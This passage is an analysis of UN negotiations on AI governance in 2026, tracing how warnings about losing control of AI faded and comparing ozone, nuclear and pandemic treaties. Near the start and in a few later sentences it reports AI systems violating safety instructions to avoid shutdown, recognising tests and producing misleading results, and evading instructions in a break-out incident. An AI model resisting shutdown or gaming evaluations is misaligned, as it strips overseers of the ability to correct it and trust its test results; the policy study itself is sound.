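The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI (2026) published its Preliminary Report on 1 July, five days before the Dialogue opened. Its executive summary warns that the gap between AI's capabilities and methods for managing its risks "may lead to catastrophic outcomes". It gives several reasons that bear directly on control:

- "Reliable methods for retaining control over highly autonomous AI systems are lacking."
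- There is no scientific guarantee that AI agents, systems that plan and act with little supervision, will follow instructions, and there is growing evidence of cases in which they have not.
- In laboratory settings, AI systems have violated their safety instructions to avoid being shut down.
- Leading systems are getting better at recognising when they are being tested and at producing misleading results that favour their continued operation.

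The fourth reason undermines pre-release testing, which is the usual response to the other three. If a system behaves well only because it has recognised a test, a good result is weak evidence of how it will behave after release. The panel also describes a dilemma for governments, because by the time they have clear evidence, it might be too late to act on it.

The shutdown result comes from laboratories, and the panel presents catastrophe as a possibility but gives no probability. The panel had only a few months to write the report, which reflects broad consensus but does not commit each member to every point. Much of the executive summary is about other subjects, including jobs, disinformation, child abuse material and the concentration of computing power in the United States and China.

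Still, this is much stronger language than governments had put in any of the five texts, and people from developing countries helped write it. Of the panel's 40 members, 19 come from the G77 and China, with two from China and one each from 17 other countries, including India, Brazil, Nigeria, Iran, Senegal and Burkina Faso. Two members are American and one is Russian. The panel's agreement shows that experts from G77 countries can accept a warning about control as part of a broader report that also takes their countries' concerns seriously, but members serve in a personal capacity, so it does not show that their governments would sign the same sentences.

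The co-chairs went further when speaking for themselves. In a press release (United Nations, 2026), Bengio said that science could not guarantee that AI would not cause catastrophic harm "either on its own or due to malicious users". Ressa said the risks to societies, to security and "to our species" were too high.

### From the report to the co-chairs' summary

The Dialogue's co-chairs, the UN ambassadors of El Salvador and Estonia, published an 18-page summary on 8 September, two months after the meeting, according to the Center on International Cooperation's *The UN Has Built a Universal Forum for AI Governance* (2026). The warnings about control had faded by then, and the intermediate documents show roughly where this happened.

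| Text | Author | On control of AI |
|---|---|---|
| Preliminary Report, 1 July | 40 experts | No reliable methods, no guarantee, resistance to shutdown in laboratories |
| News story on the report, 1 July | UN News | Keeps the first two and leaves shutdown out of its list of warnings |
| Opening speech, 6 July | Guterres | "Less and less human oversight"; asks for common baselines for frontier systems |
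| Points of convergence, 8 September | Dialogue co-chairs | Nothing |

UN News' *‘The science is here’* kept most of the panel's substance. Guterres grouped the science into three warnings, about speed, power and truth, and put the problem of control under speed. He also went beyond the panel by asking for policy, including common baselines for frontier systems and common methods "to evaluate and verify risks". These would be on the third step of the scale and perhaps near the fifth.

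UN ODET's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance*, a page from the UN's digital technology office, lists four areas in which the co-chairs found emerging convergence. The first is that AI holds promise for development if governments weigh its opportunities against its risks and build capacity as well as access. The second is that gaps in computing power, data and skills persist, and closing them requires investment. The third is that human rights, especially the protection of children, matter throughout an AI system's life. The fourth is that nobody can govern AI alone, so cooperation should aim for inclusive approaches and national rules that work together.

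Loss of control is missing, as are the words "safe" and "human oversight". The absence of the last two is surprising because the Assembly had listed them as topics in resolution 79/325. The co-chairs then combined topics into four sessions.

| Topics in 79/325 | Session in July | Nearest point of convergence |
|---|---|---|
| Safe, secure and trustworthy AI; interoperability | Both, in one session | Interoperable approaches |
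| Human rights; transparency, accountability and robust human oversight | Both, in one session | Human rights and protection of children |

In each row, the second column still includes the safety topic, while the third has only the topic paired with it. The match between points and sessions is inferred from their subjects, but the pattern is fairly clear.

The pairing may itself have softened the discussion. The facilitator opened the safety session, recorded in the United Nations' *Thematic discussion 3*, by comparing AI governance to electrical plugs, which differ between countries but work together through adapters. The comparison is useful for making countries' paperwork compatible, but it doesn't help much with a system that nobody knows how to control, because then no country has a working approach to connect with the others.

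Some speakers in that session did want substantive controls. Costa Rica, a G77 member, proposed comparable risk classifications and common incident reporting before the 2027 Dialogue. It also wanted "effective revocation" for AI agents, a reliable way to withdraw an agent's permission to act, which is close to a rule on control. Rebecca Finlay of the Partnership on AI, a non-profit, called for precautionary action on the most severe risks.

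The four points are only part of the summary, and the longer text may record such views as the opinions of some speakers rather than as common ground. Accounts of the full document stress other subjects. CADE's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance Co-Chairs’ Summary finally published* mentions divides, capacity, human rights, children and cooperation. The Center on International Cooperation thought that child protection stood out.

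The summary was not a negotiated text, so states could not delete anything from it. The two ambassadors decided what counted as convergence. IT-Online reports that one of them, Estonia's Rein Tammsaar, had himself called for "safety by design and meaningful human oversight". He presumably had no objection to the phrase, so he and his colleague more likely left it out because they judged, or feared, that governments did not agree on it. In *Connecting the IISP-AI to the Second Global Dialogue on AI* (2026), the Center on International Cooperation quotes them as writing that views still differ on the "scope, priorities and institutional forms of AI governance".

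Governments' priorities support this explanation. More than 1,500 written submissions came in before the Dialogue, and Tanner and colleagues report that governments were the only group to rank capacity-building first. Most other groups put safety first. The data do not separate rich governments from poor ones, but developing countries are a large majority of states, so they probably account for much of the governments' ranking.

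*Dialogue as Governance* (EJIL: Talk!, 2026), by three legal scholars, examined delegations' statements. It identified universal access to AI as the recurring theme that might produce commitments, and found very little about a forum to keep AI from becoming a risk to peace or security. It also noted that the G77's statement never mentions human rights, while Uruguay's national statement does so explicitly, even though Uruguay delivered both. A government can therefore hold a position and leave it out when it speaks for more than 130 countries, and the same could easily happen to a position on loss of control.

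Rich countries did not supply the missing risk language, though the EU did warn against a race to the bottom. The United States sent a White House adviser who, according to Tanner and colleagues, spoke about adoption, economic growth and deployment that preserves liberty.

Child protection did much better than loss of control because it has two advantages that loss of control lacks. The harm is already visible in every region, and no government wants to defend it. Guterres's proposed AI Child Safety Pledge is strict, and would have companies test any system that children can reach, under independent oversight, before deploying it. A government that accepts such testing for one danger may find it harder to reject for another.

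### The call for red lines

On 22 September 2025, Maria Ressa announced the Global Call for AI Red Lines in a speech at the UN. More than 200 prominent people signed it, including Bengio and several Nobel laureates. They asked governments to agree by the end of 2026 on what AI must never do or be used for, with robust enforcement. This combined the fourth and fifth steps of the scale. The organisers left the exact prohibitions to governments but gave examples, such as AI control of nuclear weapons, lethal autonomous weapons, systems that copy themselves without permission, and systems that people cannot immediately shut down.

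The United States first responded officially two days later, at a Security Council debate, where it rejected any centralised international control of AI, but its response was aimed at UN governance of AI in general. The Global Dialogue launched the following day without American support, as CSIS's *What the UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance Reveals About Global Power* notes.

Governments have since acted on some of the military examples through the December 2025 resolutions on nuclear command and autonomous weapons, though work on autonomous weapons had begun years before the call. The examples about shutdown and self-copying, which deal directly with loss of control, have not led to any UN text. No government appears to have submitted the call to the Assembly as a draft, so developing countries have never had to accept or reject it. With less than a month of 2026 left, governments have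 reached no agreement of the kind the signatories wanted.

"Red lines" has also taken on another meaning at the UN. Guterres made them one of his four priorities in July 2026, but he was referring to human rights and to people making the final decisions in courts, hospitals and policing. The campaigners' report that Global Network Initiative published that month recommended that the co-chairs' summary call for bans or moratoria on, among other things, biometric mass surveillance, social scoring and AI that makes chemical, biological or nuclear threats significantly worse. Its list does not include systems that resist shutdown. None of the report's proposed bans is among the four points of convergence.

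Ressa and Bengio had publicly asked for prohibitions before becoming co-chairs of a panel that is not allowed to prescribe any. The appointment gave them a much larger official audience, but they had to leave out that request.

### Who removed what

States' traceable interventions in these texts have mostly concerned procedure, sovereignty and the UN's authority. The clearest example of a G77 demand that would have endangered risk language was the government-run plenary, and the group dropped it. Under the final procedure, the Secretary-General and the Assembly choose the experts, rather than the selection committee that the G77 had rejected.

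In September 2024 Russia proposed a broader, last-minute amendment to the Pact for the Future, the agreement to which the Compact is annexed, stating that the UN should not intervene in matters within a state's domestic jurisdiction. Any government that wanted to refuse inspections could have cited this wording. The Republic of the Congo, on behalf of the African states, moved that the Assembly not consider the amendment, and the motion passed by 143 votes to 7, with 15 abstentions. The G77 defends non-interference in its own declarations, but most developing countries preferred to protect the agreement already negotiated.

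Since 2025, the United States has made the broadest attempts to limit UN work on AI. It has opposed both the panel and the Dialogue, and in the ITU it proposed to bar work on AI governance. China's role is less clear. It left human control out of the resolution it sponsored, but there is no public evidence that it asked other countries to leave it out of theirs.

It is mostly unknown who was responsible for leaving out the language on risk. The United States and China are responsible for the resolutions they drafted, though either may have made concessions in private. In the Compact, 79/325 and the WSIS review, a phrase could have been dropped because of a single objection from any side, or because the two ambassadors expected one. The UN summarised two explanations given when the Assembly adopted 79/325, one from the G77 and one from the EU, and neither mentioned a cut to language on risk.

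The next negotiation should be easier to follow. The Center on International Cooperation reports that the co-chairs of the second Dialogue, from Saint Kitts and Nevis and South Korea, must send "common understandings" agreed by governments to the Compact's review in September 2027. Unlike the writers of the 2026 summary, the co-chairs cannot decide alone what counts as common ground, and governments will have the panel's warnings when they negotiate. If the first draft mentions control of advanced AI and the last one doesn't, outsiders will at least know that someone removed it.

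## How earlier global agreements traded hazard controls for development and access

Developing countries offered to accept controls on dangerous technology in return for money and access long before the G77 made that offer on AI. They have bargained this way over nuclear technology, ozone-depleting chemicals and, most recently, pandemic diseases. Each time, the adopted text included the controls, but rich countries delivered their side of the bargain very unevenly. The two sides swapped positions in 2017, when developing countries supplied most of the votes for a complete ban on nuclear weapons and the nuclear-armed states stayed away.

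### The Montreal Protocol

In the 1987 Montreal Protocol, governments agreed to halve their use of chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs) by about the end of the century. CFCs, then common in refrigerators and aerosol cans, destroy the ozone layer, which shields people and crops from ultraviolet light. Developing countries that used less than 0.3 kilograms of the controlled chemicals per person could wait ten years before complying.

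The delay alone did not persuade China or India to join. By the London meeting in June 1990, the protocol had 60 parties, which accounted for more than 90% of the world's production and consumption, according to the UN Environment Programme's *Report of the 2nd Meeting of the Parties to the Montreal Protocol* (1990). But China and India had over a third of the world's population, and if their people later bought refrigerators cooled with CFCs, they could cancel out everybody else's cuts.

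In London, a representative of one developing country said that CFC quotas had forced his country to turn investors away, and that the protocol held developing countries to a level of use 70% below that of rich ones. Several developing countries said they could not meet the deadlines without more money and technology, and one delegation thought the technology should be free.

They got a fund, and wording on technology that both sides could accept. In the same package, the parties replaced the 50% cut with a complete phase-out of CFCs by 2000, as the Los Angeles Times' *53 Nations Pledge to Ban Ozone Destroyers by 2000* (1990) reported. So the control on the hazard became much stricter when rich countries agreed to pay.

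They were fairly open about the price of membership. Margaret Thatcher, the host, offered at least $9 million from Britain for the first three years, and $15 million if other major consumers joined. The Multilateral Fund, which the parties created to distribute the money, lists a budget of $160 million for 1991 to 1993, but the Los Angeles Times reported that it could reach $240 million, with a quarter coming from the United States. In June 1991 China announced that it would join, and at the same meeting the parties raised the fund to $200 million, according to Hansard (1991), the record of the British Parliament. India joined a year later.

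Besides offering funding, the Montreal Protocol put pressure on countries to join by restricting trade in the controlled chemicals with those that stayed out. Manufacturers were already developing substitutes, which added to the pressure. Pfluger (2010), in *Why the Montreal Protocol Is Not a Template for Multilateral Environmental Agreements*, credits the protocol's success to the negotiations that produced the fund and the rules on technology transfer, but warns against copying the protocol elsewhere.

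Under *Article 5* of the Montreal Protocol, in the Ozone Secretariat's text, developing countries' compliance "will depend upon" receiving money and technology. If too little arrives, a country can notify the secretariat that it cannot comply, and the parties may not start non-compliance proceedings against it until they have met and decided what to do. Rich countries that stop paying therefore lose much of their power to insist on compliance.

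Rich countries owe "agreed incremental costs", the extra expense of complying. If a factory would have spent $5 million on new CFC equipment and needs $7 million for equipment that uses a safer chemical, the fund should cover the $2 million difference. *Article 10*, also in the Ozone Secretariat's text, requires rich countries to contribute in proportion to their UN dues, on top of their other aid. If the parties can't agree on a decision about the fund, it requires two-thirds of all votes and a majority of both donors and recipients, so neither group can run the fund alone. *Financing environmental policies in the South*, an analysis of the fund, calls this equality "almost revolutionary".

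All 193 UN members have since joined the protocol. The Ozone Secretariat says the parties have phased out 99.5% of ozone-depleting substances. By 2025 the Multilateral Fund had approved about $4.5 billion, and it has supported projects in 144 countries, according to its *Pioneering environmental change*. In 2016 the parties took the same approach to hydrofluorocarbons (HFCs), replacement chemicals that do not deplete the ozone layer but warm the climate. Developing countries again got later deadlines, with the final cut due by 2045 for most of them. Almost all parties have met their first targets, according to the Ozone Secretariat's *Kigali Amendment* (2026).

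Donors have to renew the funding every three years, though, and they are contributing less. In November 2026 the parties agreed on $695 million for 2027 to 2029, including $335 million left over from earlier budgets, down from $965 million for the previous three years. The protocol's expert panel had estimated the need at $1.23 billion to $1.69 billion, according to allAfrica's *Kigali Amendment Faces Crucial Test As Countries Negotiate Funding* (2026), so the package covers between 41% and 57% of it. The Ozone Secretariat calls the support adequate, but EcoPortal's *Las Partes aprobaron una reposición de 695 millones de dólares* (2026) reports that many delegates disagreed. Under Article 5, a shortfall could become an excuse for missing targets.

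### The Non-Proliferation Treaty

Countries without nuclear weapons accepted much more intrusive controls in the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) of 1968, in return for vaguer benefits. They promised never to acquire such weapons (Article II of UNODA's *Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons (NPT)*) and agreed to let the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) check that their civilian nuclear material stayed in civilian use. In exchange, the treaty recognised their right to peaceful nuclear technology, and every party promised to pursue negotiations on disarmament.

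The treaty reaches verification, the fifth step of the scale used here for catastrophic-risk provisions, but only for non-nuclear-weapon states. vLex's *Nuclear Nonproliferation Treaty* points out that the inspections apply only to them and that the treaty has no provision for verifying what the nuclear powers do.

The United States and the Soviet Union jointly submitted the draft Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty in March 1968, and the General Assembly's First Committee debated it from 26 April to 10 June, according to the UN General Assembly (1968). The sponsors of the resolution endorsing the treaty made concessions during this process. The UN General Assembly's record of one meeting describes a new paragraph in the resolution's preamble, stating that all signatories "will be able to acquire" nuclear materials and equipment for peaceful purposes. This conceded little, because the preamble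 of a resolution isn't binding. The treaty itself obliges parties to facilitate the exchange of equipment and knowledge but doesn't guarantee any country a reactor.

The UN General Assembly's *Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons* (1968) records that the Assembly endorsed the treaty on 12 June by 95 votes to 4, with 21 abstentions. Albania, Cuba, Tanzania and Zambia voted no, and Algeria, Argentina, Brazil and India were among those that abstained. Most developing countries voted for inspections on their own territory that the nuclear powers would not face, though nobody can tell how many voted for the treaty because of its wording on access.

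The treaty did not set up a fund. The IAEA uses voluntary contributions to help poorer countries use nuclear technology in medicine, farming and energy. No article of the treaty lets a country suspend its inspections because help hasn't arrived.

The treaty has been in force since 1970 and has 191 parties, according to the United Nations' *Eleventh NPT Review Conference* (2026). India, Israel and Pakistan, which have nuclear weapons, never joined. North Korea announced its withdrawal in 2003 and then tested a nuclear weapon. The ban on acquiring weapons and the inspections have lasted for nearly all other countries.

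The longest-running complaint about the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty is that the nuclear powers never kept their commitment to pursue disarmament. Three review conferences in a row, in 2015, 2022 and 2026, ended without agreement. Tariq Rauf, a former IAEA official, writes that the parties could not agree on "a single substantive sentence about nuclear disarmament" at any of them (Rauf 2026, *The Bomb Wins Again*).

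The immediate cause of the latest failure was a dispute over Iran, so it is not straightforward evidence for that complaint. The United States insisted on references to Iran's nuclear programme, according to the Arms Control Association's *States Reaffirm Importance of Nonproliferation Treaty, But U.S.-Iran Dispute Blocks Consensus Outcome* (2026). When the conference president then sought agreement on procedure alone, Russia, China and Iran blocked that too, according to Chatham House's *Global cooperation on nuclear disarmament looks even further away* (2026). But the Arms Control Association also blames the five nuclear-armed members for the lack of new commitments. Countries on all sides still declared general support for the treaty, according to Arms Control Today's *2026 NPT Review Conference Stymied by Disputes* (2026).

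The two sides' obligations under the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty were never equally enforceable. Inspectors can check whether a country without nuclear weapons has diverted uranium, but the duty to negotiate disarmament has no deadline, and inspections can't show that a government has broken it. G77 diplomats who know this history have good reason to ask for specific funding amounts and deadlines before they accept controls on AI.

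### The Pandemic Agreement

The Pandemic Agreement has the opposite problem, because governments postponed the exchange itself. The WHO, the UN's health agency, adopted the agreement as a legally binding instrument on 20 May 2025. The vote was almost unanimous (Jahic, 2026, *Nations Unite on a Historic WHO Pandemic Agreement*). A committee of member states had approved the text the day before by 124 to 0, with 11 abstentions. The abstaining countries, which included Egypt, Iran, Italy, Poland and Russia, did not form a bloc. The United States, which was leaving the WHO, took no part.

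Governments agreed to strengthen surveillance for new diseases and outbreak prevention. The text also states that the WHO secretariat cannot order a country to change its laws or impose a lockdown. A similar combination of a duty to act on the hazard and a guarantee of sovereignty could suit the G77 in an AI agreement, though it would be awkward to reconcile with inspections.

The agreement's central bargain is over sharing pathogens. Laboratories need samples and genetic sequences of a new virus quickly, and many outbreaks start in developing countries. Those countries don't want to share samples and then be among the last to get the vaccine, as many were with COVID-19. Under the agreement, participating manufacturers would aim to give the WHO access to 20% of their production during a pandemic, at least half of it as a donation.

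Governments left the details to an annex on pathogen access and benefit-sharing, due in May 2026. PAHO, the WHO's regional office for the Americas, lists eight negotiating sessions between July 2025 and 1 May 2026. WHO (2026) announced that the negotiators agreed on 1 May that they needed more time. In June an appeal "from Geneva and from Brasília" asked the leaders of the G7, the G20 and BRICS to help finish the annex (WHO's *Open letter to leaders of G7, G20, BRICS and all nations*, 2026).

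By October the delegates were still discussing which microbes count as having pandemic potential, which laboratories and databases should take part, and who the system's advisers report to. *WHO Member States proceed carefully with PABS negotiations* (Ramakrishnan, 2026) reports that delegations described the mood as calm and positions as converging, and that some of his sources saw no reason to rush. Ramakrishnan writes for the Third World Network, which campaigns on behalf of developing countries. In mid-November governments reaffirmed their commitment to finish the annex by May 2027, according to WHO's *Member States reiterate commitment to finalize Pandemic Agreement PABS Annex* (2026).

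Governments adopted the agreement in 2025 by leaving one dispute to an annex, but no country can sign or ratify it until they adopt the annex too. More than eighteen months after the vote, the agreement has no parties, so its clauses on surveillance and prevention bind nobody, although hardly any government objects to them.

Sponsors of an AI treaty could avoid this by letting countries ratify the main text while talks on an annex continue. Developing countries would have little reason to agree if their benefits were in the annex, because they would lose their bargaining power once the controls took effect. If the inspections were in the annex instead, the United States and China would have the same incentive to let the talks drag on.

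### The ban on nuclear weapons

By 2017 many governments had lost patience waiting for the disarmament promised in the NPT. They negotiated the Treaty on the Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons at a UN conference where decisions needed only a majority, and adopted it by 122 votes to 1. The Netherlands voted no and Singapore abstained. None of the nine states with nuclear weapons took part.

The treaty forbids its parties to develop, test, possess, use or threaten to use nuclear weapons, so it is at the fourth step of the scale. The parties have not yet chosen the international authority that would verify a nuclear power's disarmament. They have not needed one because no nuclear power has joined.

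Developing countries didn't ask the nuclear powers for payment in exchange for the ban, because they wanted the ban itself. The treaty includes help for people harmed by nuclear weapons and tests. The first review conference, which ended on 4 December 2026, agreed on an international mechanism for this help but put off creating a trust fund, according to Arete News' *Nuclear weapons ban advances victim aid as powers remain outside* (2026). A majority without the richest states also has trouble funding what it agrees to do.

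The nuclear ban treaty's membership is still growing. Melissa Parke of the International Campaign to Abolish Nuclear Weapons counts 101 countries that have signed or joined, according to nuclear-news' *Exciting conclusion to the Nuclear Ban Treaty review* (2026). allAfrica's *Nuclear Weapons Do Not Make Us Safer* (2026) reports that Secretary-General António Guterres asked the rest to ratify. Supporters hope the treaty will gradually make nuclear weapons unacceptable even to governments that reject it. This may happen over decades, but so far no country has given up a nuclear weapon because of the treaty.

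The vote on the nuclear ban is strong evidence against the idea that developing countries dislike strict rules on catastrophic dangers. More than a hundred of them voted for about the strictest rule available when the burden fell on other countries. In the ozone talks, where limits on CFCs would have burdened their own industries, they wanted delays and money first. To most G77 members, a limit on the most advanced AI systems would look like the nuclear ban, a burden on other countries. India and the Gulf states would see it as a burden on their own industries, like a CFC quota.

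### How far the comparison with AI holds

| | Ozone-depleting chemicals | Nuclear technology | Pandemics | Advanced AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agreement on the hazard | Strong by 1990 | Strong | Strong | Experts disagree about loss of control |
| Who has the technology | Dozens of countries | Five nuclear-armed powers in 1968, nine now | Vaccine makers in a minority of countries | Mainly the United States and China |
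| Checking compliance | Trade records and air samples | Inspectors can count material | Difficult if a state hides an outbreak | Data centres are visible, a model's aims are not |
| Substitutes | Other chemicals | Other sources of energy | None for early samples | Weaker models, for many uses |

Governments can adopt a treaty while they still disagree about the hazard. They adopted the Montreal Protocol in 1987, before a joint assessment in 1988 and 1989 confirmed that CFCs were causing the huge ozone losses over Antarctica. The parties tightened the limits in 1990. They could act quickly because they already had a modest treaty and scientists had kept measuring. The UN has a scientific panel on AI, but there is no AI treaty for governments to tighten.

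Ozone scientists could also measure the damage. UNEP recorded that ozone over central Europe and Canada was declining by nearly 0.5% a year, a figure that a sceptical minister could not easily dismiss. There is no comparable measure for loss of control over AI. Laboratory tests and incidents like the break-out at Hugging Face show that AI systems can evade people's instructions, but not how close people are to being unable to stop one.

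Bargaining power is a bigger difference. China and India could demand money in 1990 because they could have undone the protocol by themselves, and developing countries have pathogen samples that vaccine companies need. Most G77 members have nothing comparable to withhold on AI. Bolivia, for example, has no frontier laboratories to restrain, so its vote would help to adopt a treaty but make little difference to whether the treaty worked. A few members have more to bargain with, such as the Democratic Republic of the Congo with its cobalt and the Gulf states with their sites for data centres.

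The Montreal formula would also pay countries like Bolivia very little, because it covers the extra cost of complying, and a country with no advanced AI industry would have almost none. By the Multilateral Fund's own figures, countries that used small volumes of the controlled chemicals received about $350 million of the $4.5 billion approved, or 8%. Funding depended on chemical use rather than voting strength. An AI fund built on the same principle would send most of its money to the countries with the most AI to restrain, nearly the opposite of what the G77 is asking for.

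Capacity-building would therefore need a different justification. Sponsors could present it as something given in return for support, or pay for the testing institutions that the South Centre wants developing countries to build. As a rough guide to scale, the ozone fund's $4.5 billion, spread evenly over 144 countries and 35 years, is about $900,000 per country a year. That would pay for a small team of engineers and a delegation to the talks, but not a data centre.

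Copying the ten-year delay would be riskier. China counts as a developing country under the Montreal Protocol and received the later deadlines. An AI treaty that borrowed this category could exempt one of the two leading AI powers for a decade, and American companies could move work to data centres in other exempt countries. The 0.3-kilogram limit is a better model because it based the exemption on how much a country used. An AI treaty could likewise base exemptions on a system's computing power or abilities, without mentioning development.

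Checking compliance is difficult even for chemicals and uranium. In November 2026 the Ozone Secretariat described a continuing gap between the HFC-23 emissions that countries report and the amount of the gas that scientists find in the air. The parties responded by encouraging voluntary data-sharing and asking for more analysis. According to Arete News, the IAEA has lost track of Iran's enriched uranium, and Iran says that war made inspections impossible. People still noticed both problems because gases and metals leave physical traces.

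AI development leaves fewer useful traces for inspectors than a nuclear programme does. Large data centres need so much electricity and so many chips that hiding one would be hard, and inspectors could probably establish how much computing power a laboratory has. Learning what a trained system will do is harder because, as the scientific panel reported, leading systems are getting better at recognising tests. Unlike a uranium enrichment plant, a finished model can also be copied to another country in minutes.

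The inspections would also fall on different states. The NPT shows that developing countries will accept inspectors when the great powers want them to and when they get something in return. It is a poor precedent for inspecting the great powers, because it exempts them, and a regime against loss of control would have to start inside American and Chinese laboratories. If Washington and Beijing ever jointly submitted such a text, as Washington and Moscow did in 1968, the history of the NPT suggests that most developing countries would vote for it, after asking for firmer promises than they got then.

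Substitutes for CFCs made the ozone bargain far easier. A factory could give up CFCs and keep selling refrigerators, and its customers hardly noticed. Highly autonomous AI has no such substitute, since the scientific panel found that reliable methods of keeping control over it are lacking. But much of what G77 members say they want from AI, such as better teaching, diagnosis and farming advice, probably doesn't require the most advanced systems. They would lose little at first from a limit on those systems if they could get good access to existing models. They would lose more if the leading laboratories kept improving systems that they didn't share.

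## Arguments about whether loss-of-control provisions would survive

The ozone, nuclear and pandemic negotiations could support almost any forecast about AI, because developing countries resisted hazard controls in some of them and demanded controls in others. People who make forecasts tend to rely on one of five arguments. Two are reasons to think a loss-of-control clause would fail at the UN, two are reasons to think it could pass, and the fifth is that the UN result would hardly matter.

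### Crowding out

Negotiators have limited time, and most governments put development first. If lower priorities get only the time left over, a clause on loss of control could disappear without anybody opposing it.

The Global Dialogue lasts only two days a year. If it held six hours of debate a day and each member state spoke once, each government would get less than four minutes. Tanner and colleagues note that the Dialogue has a mandate to meet only once more, and Camelli and de Mooij (2026) add in *Guidance for the New Global Dialogue on AI Governance* that it got no new money from the UN's regular budget.

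Writers more often assume than argue that other issues would crowd out loss-of-control provisions. One common assumption is that extreme risks belong in smaller forums. RUSI's *What Comes After the Paris AI Summit?* describes the 2023 Bletchley summit's focus on extreme risks as complementing wider work on benefit-sharing at the UN and elsewhere. In November 2026, an essay in *Qiushi*, the Chinese Communist Party's theory journal, recommended starting international cooperation with less sensitive subjects, such as disaster relief and public health monitoring. That order would leave control of advanced AI until late, although the essay treats such AI as a possible threat to human survival.

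Some evidence suggests that lack of time isn't the real cause. NTI's *Risky Business*, on AI and biological weapons, found that 27% of 141 developing countries, or about 38, had national AI strategies, and that none of these strategies dealt with biosecurity. A government can add a section to its own strategy at any time. Officials who leave out a catastrophic risk probably haven't considered it or don't think it is their problem, and a longer UN meeting wouldn't change that.

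The best reply is that a warning about loss of control needs only a sentence, which negotiators can quickly add to a long resolution if nobody objects. Resolution 79/325 already combines risk assessment with capacity-building. Some participants in a July forum described by Tanner and colleagues thought the scientific panel's report had taken the UN beyond capacity-building and into safety.

This reply to the crowding-out argument works less well for common standards than for warnings. Governments would have to agree on which tests to run, at what capability level to run them, and who would check the results. That could take specialists years, and a mission with three diplomats covering every economic subject has none to spare.

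### Sovereignty

The sovereignty argument has three premises:

1. Many governments insist on choosing their own rules for technology.
2. Common thresholds and inspections would take away part of that choice.
3. The governments that object include some without which the controls would be useless.

President Trump rejected global regulation of AI at the Asia-Pacific summit in Shenzhen on 19 November 2026, according to Euronews' *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation* (2026). He has not imposed thresholds at home either. Tanner and colleagues report that an executive order he signed in June lets developers voluntarily give the government up to 30 days' access to their most advanced models before release, and expressly states that it does not create mandatory licensing. If his administration won't license American laboratories itself, it is unlikely to let an international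 body do so.

China's position is similar but softer. *Qiushi* defended each state's right to choose a form of governance that suits its national conditions, and opposed imposing a single regulatory template. The G77 means much the same when it asks for policy space.

But thresholds and inspections would restrict very few of the governments that use this language. More than 150 countries have no AI computing hubs, according to Camelli and de Mooij, so most of the G77 would have no frontier data centres to inspect. Some southern campaigners already want unequal obligations. The Global Digital Justice Forum asked the UN to make "common but differentiated responsibilities" a ground norm of AI governance, borrowing a principle from climate law under which all states share a duty but some must do more than others. The Forum was concerned with digital extraction from the South rather than runaway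 systems, but the principle would also justify placing the burden of control on American and Chinese laboratories.

*Framework Convention on Global AI Challenges*, a proposal from the Canadian think tank CIGI, suggests how a treaty could do this. Its safety protocol could sort AI into four tiers:

| Level of risk | Proposed rule |
|---|---|
| Low | No internationally coordinated regulation |
| Higher | Licensing under common safety standards |
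| Very high | Development and use only in a joint international laboratory |
| Extreme | No development until sufficient safety measures exist |

Most governments would keep nearly all their freedom under these rules, but the United States and China would have to move their most valuable research into a laboratory shared with others. The sovereignty argument is therefore a good guide to what the two leading AI powers would refuse, but not to how most developing countries would vote.

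A few G77 members fall in between. Abungu, Malonza and Adan argue in *Can Apparent Bystanders Distinctively Shape an Outcome?* (2023) that some developing countries could host the data centres where companies train highly capable AI. Inspectors would then have a reason to visit those countries too.

### Linkage

Linkage depends on a difference in priorities. Both sides can gain from a joint deal if the states that want controls care about them more than they mind paying, and developing countries want money and access more than they mind the controls.

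Several proposals to the UN already have this form. Camelli and de Mooij, at New York University's Center on International Cooperation, propose one framework with six annexes. One annex would set up common testing of frontier models, and another would provide shared computing power and a voluntary trust fund or credit scheme. CCG, a Delhi research centre, and the Global Network Initiative (2026) ask for dedicated capacity-building money, concrete commitments by governments and companies, and mechanisms to hold them to account.

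An example with invented numbers shows how such a deal could work. Each number is a side's gain or loss compared with no agreement.

| | Frontier state | Developing state |
|---|---|---|
| Controls alone | +6 | −2 |
| Finance and access alone | −4 | +5 |
| Both together | +2 | +3 |

The frontier state values the controls because they also bind its rivals. The developing state dislikes them slightly, perhaps because it fears a precedent for outside rules or slower access to new models. If the clauses are considered separately and each needs both states' consent, the developing state blocks the controls and the frontier state blocks the finance. If they are combined in a package, both pass. A majority in the General Assembly could adopt the finance clause without the frontier state's consent but couldn't make that state pay.

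Now suppose that the controls start at once and the money comes later, with probability p. The developing state's expected gain is:

5p − 2

This is positive only if p is above 0.4. If the developing state thinks there is a 30% chance of being paid, it expects to lose 0.5 and votes no, even though both sides would gain if the promise were kept. It has good reason to be suspicious, because once the controls are in place, the frontier state gains 2 if it pays and 6 if it doesn't.

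The same formula also covers partial payment if p is the share of the promised benefit that arrives. Donors to the ozone fund recently covered between 41% and 57% of the estimated need. At those shares, the developing state would gain between 0.05 and 0.85, hardly enough to justify a difficult vote at home.

One solution is to let the developing state suspend the controls if the money doesn't come, much as the Montreal Protocol excuses poorer countries that don't receive help. Suppose it can do so after a fraction t of the controls' intended life, and that the benefits build up evenly. A frontier state that refuses to pay now gets 6t instead of 6, so paying is better for it if:

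6t < 2, or t < 1/3

If the controls were due to last nine years, the developing state would have to be able to stop them within three.

Most G77 members would have nothing to suspend, because the controls would operate in other countries' laboratories. They would be safer receiving the money before the controls begin, or in instalments as each stage begins.

Promises of access to AI are also hard to trust. Pax Silica, an American-led group that works on supply chains for chips and AI, had 24 signatories by this summer. Tanner and colleagues report that many of them wanted reassurance about their access to American frontier models after the US government put a hold on the release of Anthropic's Fable 5. If these partners are nervous, countries outside the group should probably assume that promises of access made to them are even less likely to be kept.

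The weakest assumption in the example is that the frontier state values the controls at +6. If it valued them at −1, the package would leave it 5 worse off, and it would have no reason to offer any money. A negative value seems closer to current American policy. European governments could finance the deal instead and perhaps win the G77's votes, but the United States would still refuse to be bound. Linkage can solve the problem of winning votes, which is probably easier than getting the United States to accept binding controls.

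### Shared exposure

If people lost control of a powerful AI system, the damage would probably spread beyond the country that built it. A government without frontier developers can't prevent this through its own laws, and it gets few of the profits from the race to build such systems. It should therefore want limits on the developers, even if nobody pays it for its vote.

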